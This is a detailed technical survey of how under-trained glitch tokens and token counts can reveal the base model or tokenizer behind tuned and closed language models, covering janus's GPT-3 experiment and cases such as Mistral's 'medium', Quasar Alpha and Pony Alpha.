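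*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, which reuses the three tasks of repeating, spelling and counting. In *GlitchPatch* (2026), a paper on repairing glitch tokens, the same group applied GlitchQuiz to every token of ten models. They scored only the models' written answers, so someone without access to the weights could run the same test with three requests per token.

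| Detector | Access to the model | What counts as a glitch | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | embeddings and probabilities | below 1% on all three prompts | 20 | 556 |
| GlitchHunter | embeddings and answers | failure on any of three tasks | – | – |
| GlitchProber | internal layers and labelled examples | failure on one repeat request | 6,425 | – |
| GlitchMiner | gradients and probabilities | not the top guess on any of three prompts | 532 in first 2,000 | 1,164 in first 2,000 |
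| GlitchQuiz | answers only | failure on any of three tasks | – | 22,026 |

The lower four rows concern chat or instruction-tuned versions of the models, which may account for part of the gap.

A strict definition of under-trained tokens is more useful for tracing lineage than a long list of candidates. Models can fail to spell or count the letters of words they have read many times. In the *GlitchPatch* tests, only 55% of the tokens classed as glitches failed the repetition task. Land and Bartolo's standard produces fewer tokens, but training is much more likely to have left them almost untouched, and fine-tuning should preserve the oddities of such tokens best.

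### What is known about recent vocabularies

For models released in 2025 and 2026, much of the available evidence consists of such broad counts. Tang and colleagues report these in *GlitchPatch*:

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed any of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 36,045 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 | 48,287 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 29,451 |
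| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 17,377 | 31,040 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 20,444 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 | 20,426 |

Between 7% and 9% of the tokens in each vocabulary failed the repetition task, well above the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed as under-trained. The test required an exact copy and included partial characters, which Land and Bartolo exclude, so these figures don't show that under-training has become more common. A tester could start with the lists and then apply the embedding ranking and the 1% limit.

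The same paper cites user reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. One report describes an endless repetition loop, which can have causes other than an under-trained token.

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a post from January 2025, describes a search through 70,698 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly released weights. Its author set aside most tokens with Chinese or broken characters, asked the model twice to repeat each of the others, and sorted the failures by hand. Many of these failures were fragments of longer words, and a large group came from Cebuano and other Philippine languages. The model read " Nameeee" variously as an emoji, an unusual symbol or an abbreviation containing an "M".

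The post describes r1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, as a layer on top of V3 and says that all the odd tokens carry over. It describes the smaller "distilled" versions of r1 as much closer to the base models DeepSeek made them from. Both claims are what we would expect if the models inherited their weights, but the post doesn't compare the models token by token to support either claim. It also gives examples in which V3 and r1 react differently to the same token.

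A commenter on the post pointed out that "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token in this vocabulary on its own, but the tokenizer splits it into several pieces when a quotation mark precedes it, so the model never receives the intended token. Spaces cause a similar problem, because DeepSeek's chat page strips them from both ends of a message, even when they belong to the token.

### Which tokens tell candidate bases apart

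Even a severely under-trained token is of little use if every candidate fails on it. " ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 72B Chat and StableLM2 12B, three models from different companies whose vocabularies all derive from the same OpenAI tokenizer. A failure on this string therefore suggests a vocabulary derived from that tokenizer, but hardly helps to choose among the three models. Tang and colleagues report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that some glitch tokens can trigger unsafe answers across model families and even across tokenizers, so those tokens would be even weaker evidence of the base model.

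" SolidGoldMagikarp" is more informative because Land and Bartolo confirmed it in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Suppose a model uses GPT-2's vocabulary and these three models are the only candidate bases. If the model can't repeat the string, GPT-2 becomes less likely, but the result doesn't distinguish GPT-J from Phi-2. To do that, the tester needs a token that only one of them can repeat.

Such tokens can be plentiful when candidates trained on different text. OLMo v1.7 and Pythia 6.7B have almost the same vocabulary, but OLMo has 178 confirmed tokens and Pythia has 14, so at least 150 tokens are on OLMo's list but not on Pythia's. Not all of them will separate the two models well. A token may be missing from a list because the model repeats it easily, because its probability was 1.1%, or because it fell just outside the top 2%. Testers should therefore compare the actual probabilities.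 A token that reaches 0.1% in one candidate and 95% in another is a much better choice than one at 0.9% and 1.1%.

Candidates trained on the same text are harder to tell apart. Pythia and GPT-NeoX, for example, have nearly the same vocabulary and were trained on the same dataset, and both fail on "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav". If two models fail on the same tokens, only their wrong answers can distinguish them, so testers should compare those answers too.

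Two models may give the same wrong answer without sharing weights. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, the model turns "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY", a word familiar from software licences. An unrelated model that knows the word could do the same. Wu and colleagues report that the chat version of Llama 2 7B repeats "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", as "hello world". The answer has no apparent connection to the Dutch word, but programmers use "hello world" so often as sample text that another model might also fall back on it. An unusual answer such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is better evidence of shared weights.

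The model's answer to a test token should also be stable. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model uncertain, and a small change in the weights may be enough to change the top answer for these tokens. They could still be useful to a tester who can see the probabilities of several answers, but if the model returns only text, a token that produces one wrong answer with high probability is safer.

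Finally, failures on different tokens are not always independent. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), which traces the origins of the early glitch tokens, notes that many belong to "nested" families, in which one token contains another, as " TheNitromeFan" contains " TheNitrome". If a model fails on both, the second failure adds little evidence. The same is true of tokens that share a default answer. DeepSeek-V3 responds to many unrelated tokens with the symbols "►▼", so ten such answers give a tester little more evidence than one.

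### A selection checklist

1. Collect the tokenizers of all candidate bases and group the candidates by vocabulary. Work within one group at a time, since a token can't separate models by their training if only one of them has it.
2. Remove partial characters, unreachable tokens and special tokens.
3. Rank the rest by input-embedding length, or by cosine distance to known unused tokens if the embeddings are tied or had no weight decay.
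4. Prompt every candidate in the group with the leading tokens from all the rankings, using the same prompts, and record the probabilities as well as the failures.
5. Keep tokens with a wide gap in probability between candidates. Add a few on which all candidates fail but give different wrong answers.
6. Drop fragments that any model could complete, and keep only one token from each nested family or group with the same default answer.
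7. Repeat each test with several wordings and discard tokens whose answers keep changing.
8. Run the final prompt through the tokenizer to check that quotation marks and spaces leave the token in one piece.
9. Search common fine-tuning collections for the remaining tokens, as Li and colleagues did with Alpaca and ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. A token that occurs there may have lost its oddity.
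10. Prefer obscure tokens to famous ones such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

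## Comparing token probabilities with candidate base models: the GPT-3 experiment

After choosing the tokens, the tester compares how the tested model and the candidate base models respond to them. In February 2023 a pseudonymous researcher, janus, did this for seven of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, using the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface reported at the time. Another researcher, jdp, had proposed recognising models by how they handle inputs unlike their training data, and glitch tokens were an easy way to try this.

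At the time, OpenAI offered five base models that could be candidates. Four formed the original GPT-3 series, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. In the OpenAI forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, one user quotes OpenAI's sizes for three of them: about 1 billion weights for babbage, 6.7 billion for curie and 175 billion for davinci. OpenAI's list left out ada, which another user estimated from benchmark scores at about 350 million. The fifth candidate, code-davinci-002, was newer, and OpenAI had trained it on both ordinary text and computer code.

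Four of the seven tuned models matched the four sizes of the original series: text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001. The other three were the older davinci-instruct-beta and the newer text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each name suggests a base model, so janus could check most results against an expected answer. But the names can mislead, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 derive from code-davinci-002, not davinci.

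### Why reading the answers was not enough for the smaller models

janus began by reading the text that the models generated. For the largest models that was enough, because code-davinci-002 shared the answers "disperse" and "distribute" with the models tuned from it. The smaller tuned models also gave plainly odd answers, but janus couldn't tell whether the smaller base models shared the oddities, because their output varied so much from one sample to the next.

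The probabilities that janus measured afterwards explain the difference. When the prompt already contained the start of an answer, code-davinci-002 gave a 32.0% chance to "dis", the first token of "disperse", and a 32.7% chance to "dist", the first token of "distribute". About two in three samples would begin with one of these tokens, so a tester would notice within a few tries. davinci would produce either one only about once in 2,500 samples.

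For text-curie-001, the distinguishing token was "Go". Its likely base, curie, gave "Go" a probability of 2.8%, or about one sample in 36, while no other candidate would produce it more than about once in 14,000 samples. A tester who knew what to look for could have found it, since 100 samples from curie have a 94% chance of containing at least one "Go". Someone skimming a few dozen varied answers would probably miss it.

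Sampling is almost useless for telling ada from davinci. The tuned model favoured "Re", which ada produces about three times in 1,000 samples and davinci about twice. In 23,500 samples from each, the expected counts would be 70 and 48. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between such counts by about 11, so even this many samples would give only modest evidence that the two models differ. A single request for log-probabilities gives a model's probability for "Re" directly.

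janus also tried lowering the temperature, which revealed nothing interesting, since output at temperature 0 hides any preference that comes second or lower.

### From a favoured token to a likely base

The method that janus settled on has four steps.

1. Ask the tuned model to repeat the glitch token. janus used a wording from Rumbelow and Watkins, "Please can you repeat back the string ' SolidGoldMagikarp' to me?", and in some cases added the first words of an answer.
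2. Look at the tuned model's probabilities for the next token and note one that it strongly favours.
3. Give each candidate base exactly the same prompt and read the log-probability of that same token.
4. Check whether one candidate gives the token a far higher probability than the others do.

In the third step, the token may be thousands of places down a base model's ranking, so an interface that lists only the top few tokens won't show it. If the interface can score supplied text, the tester can append the token to the prompt and read its log-probability.

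For text-curie-001, the five log-probabilities of "Go" were −11.95 in ada, −11.77 in babbage, −3.579 in curie, −9.543 in davinci and −9.541 in code-davinci-002. The best candidate is curie, and code-davinci-002 is the runner-up by a hair. Subtracting log-probabilities is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so the lead is

margin = e^(best − runner-up) = e^(−3.579 + 9.541) = e^5.962 ≈ 388

Curie gives "Go" 388 times the probability that any other candidate gives it. The tuned model's own probability for "Go", 11.9%, is used only to pick the token, not to calculate this ratio, and here a fairly mild preference was enough.

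Unrelated models also disagree with one another, so a margin has to be compared with the size of that disagreement. A rough measure of it is the highest probability among the other four candidates divided by the lowest. For "Go" this ratio is about 11, so the other candidates differ far less from one another than curie differs from all of them.

| Tuned model | Answer opening in the prompt | Favoured token | Best candidate | Runner-up | Margin | Spread of the other four |
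|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | none | Re (24.43%) | ada (0.2964%) | davinci (0.2043%) | 1.45 | 2.3 |
| text-babbage-001 | none | An (65.17%) | babbage (0.4605%) | code-davinci-002 (0.1861%) | 2.47 | 2.1 |
| text-curie-001 | The string " | Go (11.91%) | curie (2.790%) | code-davinci-002 (0.007184%) | 388 | 11 |
| text-davinci-001 | The string " | inc (67.23%) | babbage (0.01604%) | code-davinci-002 (0.006510%) | 2.46 | 84 |
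| davinci-instruct-beta | none | e (22.75%) | babbage (0.07210%) | davinci (0.05702%) | 1.26 | 1.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | The word is ' | dis (99.99%) | code-davinci-002 (32.04%) | davinci (0.03745%) | 856 | 13 |
| text-davinci-003 | The word is ' | dist (99.84%) | code-davinci-002 (32.74%) | ada (0.05664%) | 578 | 20 |

janus named the best candidate as the base in five cases and named none for text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta. Three of the five matches are strong. For text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, one candidate leads by a factor of hundreds, and ordinary differences between the models can hardly account for that.

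### Why the margin alone cannot decide

The other two matches are much weaker. With "Re", ada leads davinci by a factor of 1.45, but davinci leads curie by a factor of 2.3, and neither of those two is a plausible base for text-ada-001. A lead as small as ada's could easily be due to chance, and with five candidates a random pick would be right one time in five. The lead that links text-babbage-001 to babbage is only slightly larger than the spread among the other candidates.

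Babbage also leads for text-davinci-001, by a factor of 2.46, which is almost exactly the margin that janus accepted for text-babbage-001 (the differences in log-probability are 0.902 and 0.906). But babbage can't be the base model if text-davinci-001 is as large as its name suggests, because instruction tuning doesn't expand a model from about 1 billion weights to 175 billion. janus was right not to name babbage here, but a rule based on the margin would accept both matches or neither. One commenter noted that the evidence linking text-davinci-001 to babbage, a match no one believes, is stronger than the evidence linking text-ada-001 to ada, and so didn't think the ada result should count as a solid success.

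janus's reason for leaving the two cases open was that none of the base models gave the favoured token a particularly high probability. This suggests a rule based on the level, and any cut-off between about 0.08% and 0.29% would reproduce all seven verdicts. But the level depends partly on how common a token is in ordinary text. With a cut-off of 0.1%, for example, four of the five candidates would pass for text-ada-001. The level may help to decide whether to name a base at all, but it doesn't help much in choosing one.

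Requiring the margin to exceed the spread among the other candidates works somewhat better. This rule keeps the three strong matches, narrowly keeps babbage, and rejects ada, text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta. It was still fitted to seven results after they were known, and a spread calculated from four models is a crude measure. But it does show that the lead of 2.46 for text-davinci-001 means very little, because the probabilities the other four candidates assign to "inc" differ by a factor of 84.

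It isn't clear why the two davinci models failed to match davinci. OpenAI may have started from a version of davinci that it never released, in which case the true parent was not among the candidates. Tuning may have changed how these models respond to the string, or the favoured token may have been a poor choice and another might have identified the parent. A tester who always named the highest-scoring candidate would have attributed both models to babbage, so a usable procedure has to allow the answer "none of these".

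### Different prompts and a single token

janus did not use the same prompt throughout. All three cases without an answer opening have margins below 2.5, while three of the four with an opening have margins in the hundreds. The wording of the prompt may therefore explain much of the gap between the strong and the weak results.

There is good reason to expect this. If the prompt stops after the question, the next token starts whatever text follows. "Re" could begin "Repeat" or "Really", and "An" could begin "And" or "Answer", all of which could appear without a glitch token in the prompt. All five base models gave both tokens probabilities of roughly 0.1% to 0.5%. If the prompt continues with an opening such as *The string "*, the next token should start the string. The model then has to produce something in place of a token it can't repeat, so the glitch token affects the next-token probabilities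 much more directly.

This complicates janus's general observation that larger base models respond to these tokens more like their tuned versions do. The margins rise with size from ada (1.45) to babbage (2.47) to curie (388), but only curie's prompt included an answer opening, so the jump at curie could come from the prompt. Davinci, about 26 times as large as curie, should show the clearest connection of the four, but it was the only one janus could not link to any tuned model.

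A useful control would have been to replace " SolidGoldMagikarp" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and measure the probability of "Re" again in every candidate. If ada still led by a factor of 1.45, the glitch token would have contributed nothing to its lead. The lead would instead reflect a general tendency to start sentences in a certain way, which text-ada-001 might well have inherited. janus did not report such a comparison.

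All the published figures concern one glitch token. janus mentioned similar results with others but did not show them, so it is unclear whether they would have strengthened the weak matches or resolved the open cases. The wording of the request could also matter. Rumbelow and Watkins wrote twelve slightly different versions and found only two tokens that led to the same answer with all of them, including " Dragonbound", which always produced "Deity". A margin measured with one token and one wording could look quite different with another, especially if it is only 1.45.

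### One base model, two wrong words

The results for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 also show that tuning can strengthen an odd prediction inherited from the base model. Given the same prompt, code-davinci-002 divides about 65% of its probability almost equally between "dis" and "dist". Each tuned model puts over 99% on one of the two.

| Model | dis | dist |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 32.04% | 32.74% |
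| text-davinci-002 | 99.99% | 0.0000004% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.1483% | 99.84% |

In a language model, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores before softmax:

score of "dist" − score of "dis" = log-probability of "dist" − log-probability of "dis"

For code-davinci-002 the difference is 0.021, so "dist" and "dis" are almost equally likely. For text-davinci-003 it is 6.5, which makes "dist" about 670 times as likely as "dis". For text-davinci-002 it is −19.35, which makes "dis" about 250 million times as likely as "dist".

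Instruction tuning often makes a model more certain of its first choice, but here it must also have shifted the scores of "dist" and "dis" relative to each other. If tuning had only stretched the existing differences between scores, both tuned models would prefer "dist", because code-davinci-002 very slightly prefers it. Since the starting difference is only 0.021, a tiny shift is enough to put "dis" ahead, and growing certainty can then turn that small lead into a very large one.

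OpenAI tuned the two models differently, so it is not surprising that they produced different words. It trained text-davinci-002 on example answers written by people and on model answers that reviewers had given top marks. For text-davinci-003 it used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither process seems likely to have included requests to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", so the difference was probably a side effect of training on other things, though no one has tested this.

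janus attributed the minute probability of "dist" in text-davinci-002 to a general narrowing of that model's output, not to any particular aversion to "dist". The model gives most tokens other than its first choice almost no probability. A commenter suggested that the two tuned models might look more alike if one compared the ranks of tokens instead of their probabilities, since "dist" could have a minute probability and still be among the leading alternatives. janus guessed that this was right and planned to check.

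It is better to compare a tuned model with base models than with its tuned relatives. If text-davinci-002 had been a candidate for the base of text-davinci-003, it would have come last, because its probability for "dist" is about 7,000 times lower than that of babbage, the lowest of the five base models. The reverse comparison shows a faint sign of the relationship, as text-davinci-003 gives "dis" about four times the probability that davinci does. Someone who saw only the different answers from text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 might well conclude that the models were unrelated, but their base model produces both words.

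Both large margins therefore depend on how a single base model responds to a single token, so they are not two independent successes. It is also uncertain whether "distribute" is exclusive to this group of models. Rumbelow and Watkins include it in a table of completions without specifying whether it came from ChatGPT or from davinci-instruct-beta, an older GPT-3 model. If it came from davinci-instruct-beta, the word alone is weaker evidence than it looks, and the measured probabilities matter more.

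### What OpenAI disclosed about the models' descent

OpenAI described how some of these models were related in an online index for researchers. According to *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), which cites the index as it stood on 15 January 2023, text-davinci-003 builds on text-davinci-002, which derives from code-davinci-002. Both of janus's matches with code-davinci-002 agree with this. But they were not blind predictions, because the index was public before the experiment and janus described the answer as already known.

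The index also introduced the name GPT-3.5 for the newer group. AIwire (2022) reported in December that OpenAI used the name for a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. Until then, outsiders had little reason to doubt that text-davinci-002 was a newer version of GPT-3. A test with " SolidGoldMagikarp" could have given them one, since davinci gives "dis" a probability of 0.04% and code-davinci-002 gives it 32%. These are the only two of the seven cases where the test points to a different base from the one the name suggests, and OpenAI's account supports the test result.

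OpenAI (2022) said it fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, but did not name the model. janus considered code-davinci-002 to be ChatGPT's base too. The shared answer "distribute" is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI having started from text-davinci-003 or an unreleased relative, because any descendant of code-davinci-002 could have inherited the answer.

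The results for the smaller models are harder to check because there is less documentation. OpenAI's index described how the company had tuned text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, but their base models, babbage and curie, are inferred from their names, as is ada for text-ada-001. The inference is reasonable, and all three results agree with it. By the same reasoning, davinci is the expected base of text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, which both belong to the older GPT-3 generation. In the test, davinci ranked third for text-davinci-001 and second for davinci-instruct-beta.

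| Tuned model | Expected base | Grounds | janus's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | OpenAI's index | match, large margin |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | OpenAI's index | match, large margin |
| text-curie-001 | curie | name | match, large margin |
| text-babbage-001 | babbage | name | match, small margin |
| text-ada-001 | ada | name | match, very small margin |
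| text-davinci-001 | davinci | name and generation | unresolved |
| davinci-instruct-beta | davinci | name and generation | unresolved |

On a generous count, janus identified the bases of five of the seven models and made no wrong attributions. If only large margins count, the number falls to three, and those three models come from just two bases. Another commenter praised the work but warned that such tests need to be checked thoroughly on models whose descent is known, to measure how often they give false matches and miss real ones. Janus tested only seven models from one company with one token, which isn't enough to estimate those rates.

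Nobody can now use OpenAI's public API to extend the experiment with the original models. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that all seven tuned models and the four original GPT-3 bases would become unavailable on 4 January 2024. Programs that requested ada or babbage would automatically get babbage-002, and those that requested curie or davinci would get davinci-002. Anyone who reran an old script on the bases after that date would have measured the replacements instead, possibly without noticing. OpenAI's *All models* now lists both replacements as shut down too.

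The same announcement directed developers to OpenAI's newer chat interface, which did not yet report log-probabilities for generated tokens. A tester with only that interface would have had to work from the text of the answers.

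## Testing a closed model that returns only text

When a service returns only text, a tester can still ask the model to repeat strings that are under-trained in each candidate base model and see which ones it gets wrong. Services can add or withdraw log-probabilities at any time, so the current documentation is worth checking before settling for this test.

janus used the tested model's log-probabilities only to find its favoured answer, so a tester who can download the candidates and read their probabilities needs only the wrong answer from the closed model. Writing the opening of the model's reply seemed to help janus a great deal, but a chat service may not allow it. The true base may also be closed.

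### Running the repetition test

The simplest prompt, from *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, instructs the model to repeat only the requested string, which follows in quotation marks. Land and Bartolo used a more elaborate prompt for closed models. They asked for help reformatting a few lines of Python code that contained a list of "passwords", so that each password was on its own line. They warned the model to copy every password exactly, however strange it looked, because the program would otherwise break. They found that this prompt produced fewer misleading failures than other formats, perhaps because a model is less likely to correct a password than an odd word in a sentence.

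Each password contained a test token, sometimes after a label such as "llama2:" that named the model the token came from. The label keeps the string from starting with a space, which models often drop after a quotation mark even when the token is normal. It also shows which string is missing if the model leaves the token out. Neutral labels such as "A1:" would serve both purposes without naming a candidate to the model being tested.

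The list should contain a group of strings for each candidate, plus controls that any model ought to copy. The controls should include both ordinary words and nonsense strings, because glitch tokens look strange and a model might fail on any strange text. Rumbelow and Watkins tried 100 random strings of letters and digits on the three models whose results with odd tokens appear above. GPT-2 small repeated 89 of them, GPT-2 XL 94 and GPT-J all 100. A single failure is weak evidence in GPT-2 small, which also failed on many ordinary words, but much stronger evidence in GPT-J, which made no mistakes on either set of controls.

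Repeating trials guards against accidents, but testing a new string gives more evidence than retesting an old one. Suppose a model fails on 5% of ordinary strings. The chance that it fails on four unrelated strings by accident is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If the tester instead tests one string four times, and the model always handles that string the same way, the chance of four failures is still 5%. Varying the wording of the request also helps, since Wu and colleagues warn that the result of a single repetition test can depend heavily on its prompt. Each attempt should start a new conversation so that one wrong answer can't influence the next.

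A program, rather than the model itself, should compare the answers with the originals, because Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's older models often couldn't tell their own wrong output from the input.

### What to record

The model's exact wrong answers are most worth comparing with a candidate base, and recording only that it failed would lose most of the evidence. In Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023), GPT-4 turns " davidjl", probably another name from the Reddit counting forum, into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

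A wrong answer can also indicate whether the model has trouble reading a token or writing it. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that GPT-5, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", returned a Malayalam word meaning "people". GPT-5 seems to have picked up the word's rough meaning, so the problem is probably more with writing the token than with reading it. This failure differs from the answer "distribute", which was unrelated in meaning.

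| What comes back | Example | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" | high, if a candidate base favours the same word |
| A related word | "people" for "population", in another language | moderate at best, since other models may know the meaning too |
| A slightly different spelling | "werden" for "wurden" (Llama 2 13B Chat) | low, since both are common German words |
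| A comment on the request | "You are asking me to repeat the string" for " Assuming" (text-davinci-003) | low, unless a candidate makes the same comment |
| One answer for several strings | three different passwords treated as identical | counts as one failure, not three |
| No answer, or one that breaks off | GPT-4o's response to the character 頃 | unclear, because a filter could have the same effect |

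The two examples from Llama 2 13B Chat and text-davinci-003 come from Li and colleagues' catalogue of glitch-token failures. The password example comes from an exchange that Land and Bartolo reproduce, in which the reply incorrectly warned that the second and third strings were the same as the first. A model would treat the strings as identical if their embeddings had all shrunk to almost zero.

### Estimating probabilities from repeated answers

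If the service lets the user keep some randomness in the answers, many short replies to the same question give a rough estimate of the missing probabilities. With n replies, the typical error in an estimated probability p is

error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an answer has a true probability of 32%, like code-davinci-002's "dis", an estimate from 200 replies is typically off by about 3.3 percentage points. Rare answers need many more replies, and a tester would need about 2,000 for a 95% chance of seeing text-davinci-003's "dis" even once.

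*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) builds a fingerprint from how often a model gives each possible one-token answer. The method needs no log-probabilities, long texts or specially crafted prompts. It is meant to check whether a reseller or other intermediary provides the model it advertises, which recent audits give customers reason to doubt. This is easier than identifying a base model, because a resold copy should answer ordinary questions just as the original does, whereas instruction tuning is meant to change those answers.

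### Mistral's "medium" and "large" models

Land and Bartolo's best case for inherited weights involves Mistral, a French company that has released some models openly and sold access to others only through its interface. Mistral did not consistently provide tokenizer information for the closed models, but an early version of one of them, "medium", had leaked under the name "miqu". The leak gave some indication that "medium" derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

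The password list for this test contained three strings from Llama 2, including " Mediabestanden" and " Portály", and three from Mistral's open models, including " febbra". "Medium" could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, while "Large" failed on those typical of Mistral's "small" and Mixtral models. Combining both groups in one request is sensible because a model that garbles one group but copies the other can't simply be bad at copying.

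The result for "medium" shows that the model probably used Llama 2's vocabulary and had rarely seen the same strings in training. It most likely inherited Llama 2's weights. Mistral could have trained a new model with Meta's tokenizer, but it had no obvious reason to, since it had its own, and the leak was independent evidence for Llama 2. Only the leak indicates that the base was the 70B version, since Land and Bartolo list " Mediabestanden" and " Portály" for both the 7B and 70B versions.

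The result for "large" is much less informative about weights, because a company that trains several models from scratch will often give them the same tokenizer, and similar training text would leave similar tokens under-trained. "Large" also sometimes output special tokens, including one for tool calls, that later appeared in the published tokenizer of Mistral's open 8x22B model. This confirms the link between the vocabularies but doesn't show whether one model started from the other's weights.

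Land and Bartolo illustrate these tests with individual exchanges and give no failure rates, so readers can't calculate how often "medium" failed on each group.

### Claude and the OpenAI models before GPT-4o

Land and Bartolo had no open model related to Anthropic's Claude models to search, but they did have a tokenizer for Claude 2, which Anthropic had included in its software for developers. They searched it for long tokens that are part of even longer ones, since these are likely to be leftovers from merging. Candidates included "TrileptonPatTuple", which is part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC", and "BFrontend", which is part of "DVBFrontend".

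Some of these candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to work on the Claude 3 models. Claude 3 may still have had under-trained tokens. Anthropic's software included a remark that the old tokenizer was not accurate for Claude 3, so the newer models probably received "TrileptonPatTuple" as several ordinary tokens. If a model copies every test string, a tester without some idea of its tokenizer can't tell whether it has a different base or just splits the strings differently.

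OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several other companies have built vocabularies on the one it used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Land and Bartolo could therefore test OpenAI's closed models with under-trained tokens from those companies' open models. These tokens included " ForCanBeConverted", "useRalative" and " typingsJapgolly". Every OpenAI model they tested from before GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens, either producing other strings or repeating text.

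The list came partly from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama 3. Nobody thinks GPT-4 descends from either, so these failures point only to a shared vocabulary. The Mistral case is stronger only because there was other evidence and a borrowed tokenizer was a less plausible explanation.

GPT-4o has a new, larger vocabulary, so the old list no longer applied. Land and Bartolo found new candidates by analysing the tokenizer. The character 頃 appeared to make the model end its answer, and several other problem tokens seemed to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes a more direct method for OpenAI's later models, which all use GPT-4o's tokenizer. GPT-oss uses it too, and OpenAI has released that model's weights, so researchers can use its embeddings to find test strings for GPT-5. The Abkhaz word was found this way.

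### Quasar Alpha

OpenRouter offers many companies' models through one interface. Since 2025, it has released several under code names before their developers announced them, giving outsiders real models to identify. The first was Quasar Alpha, which OpenRouter's *"Stealth" model* (2025), dated 3 April, describes only as a coming model from "one of the model labs".

One clue did involve a glitch token. According to 16x Engineer (2025), the Reddit user nekofneko found that Quasar Alpha mishandled the Chinese phrase "给主人留下些什么吧", roughly "leave something for the owner". GPT-4o's tokenizer stores the phrase as a single token, number 177431, and users had already reported the same trouble with GPT-4o. The cause is more likely under-training of the token than the tokenizer itself, which 16x Engineer blames.

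This pointed to OpenAI's vocabulary. 16x Engineer notes that another laboratory could have used the same tokenizer, and that the fault could also have come from the connection between OpenRouter and the user's chat program. The article reports that both models had trouble with the phrase. The same wrong translation from both would have been better evidence of shared weights, but the article doesn't report one.

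Most of the other clues concerned the interface. The model's response IDs began with "chatcmpl-", as OpenAI's do, and its tool-call IDs followed OpenAI's format. Kilo Code's *Quasar Alpha* adds that the interface accepted a "name" field that only OpenAI and xAI supported. Such details show whose software handles the requests, or whose software someone has copied. Kilo Code allowed that somebody might be "trying really hard to mimic OpenAI's API". A rival theory was that the model came from SILX AI, a small lab with its own series of Quasar models, but 16x Engineer doubted that the lab could afford to process some 10 billion tokens a day.

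The AI researcher Sam Paech compared the style of Quasar Alpha's answers with those of other models and found GPT-4.5 Preview closest. *GLM-5* (2026), a later article about another preview, reports that Quasar Alpha was GPT-4.1. The clues had identified the right company, but the closest match in style was a different model. The Chinese phrase could not have helped to choose between OpenAI's models since GPT-4o, because they all use the same tokenizer.

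### Pony Alpha and the counting of tokens

The most detailed first-hand account of identifying Pony Alpha, which appeared on 6 February 2026, is *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026). It uses token counts instead of glitch tokens. Services usually report how many tokens a request used, for billing, and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

The total token count includes hidden instructions that the service adds, so the method compares totals between prompts. In davedean's example, the total is 2,014 tokens for "Hello" and 2,018 for "Hello elephant". The extra word therefore adds four tokens, which rules out any tokenizer that stores it as one. davedean measured 17 strings this way and compared the results with four public tokenizers.

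| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, world! | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Special tokens from GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches out of all 17 strings | – | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

GLM is the model family of Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. The totals of 16 matches for GLM-4 and 10 or 11 for the others understate GLM-4's lead, because six of the 17 strings, such as "Hello, world!", give the same count in every tokenizer. On the remaining 11, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen2.5 five times and the other two four times each.

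davedean took the one mismatch, the emoji, as a sign that Z.ai had updated its tokenizer for a newer model. That may be right, though almost any single mismatch can be explained this way once the answer seems clear. davedean also stated plainly that the method identifies a "tokenizer family" and not a particular model. The guess that Pony Alpha was GLM-5 rested on rumours about Z.ai's release plans.

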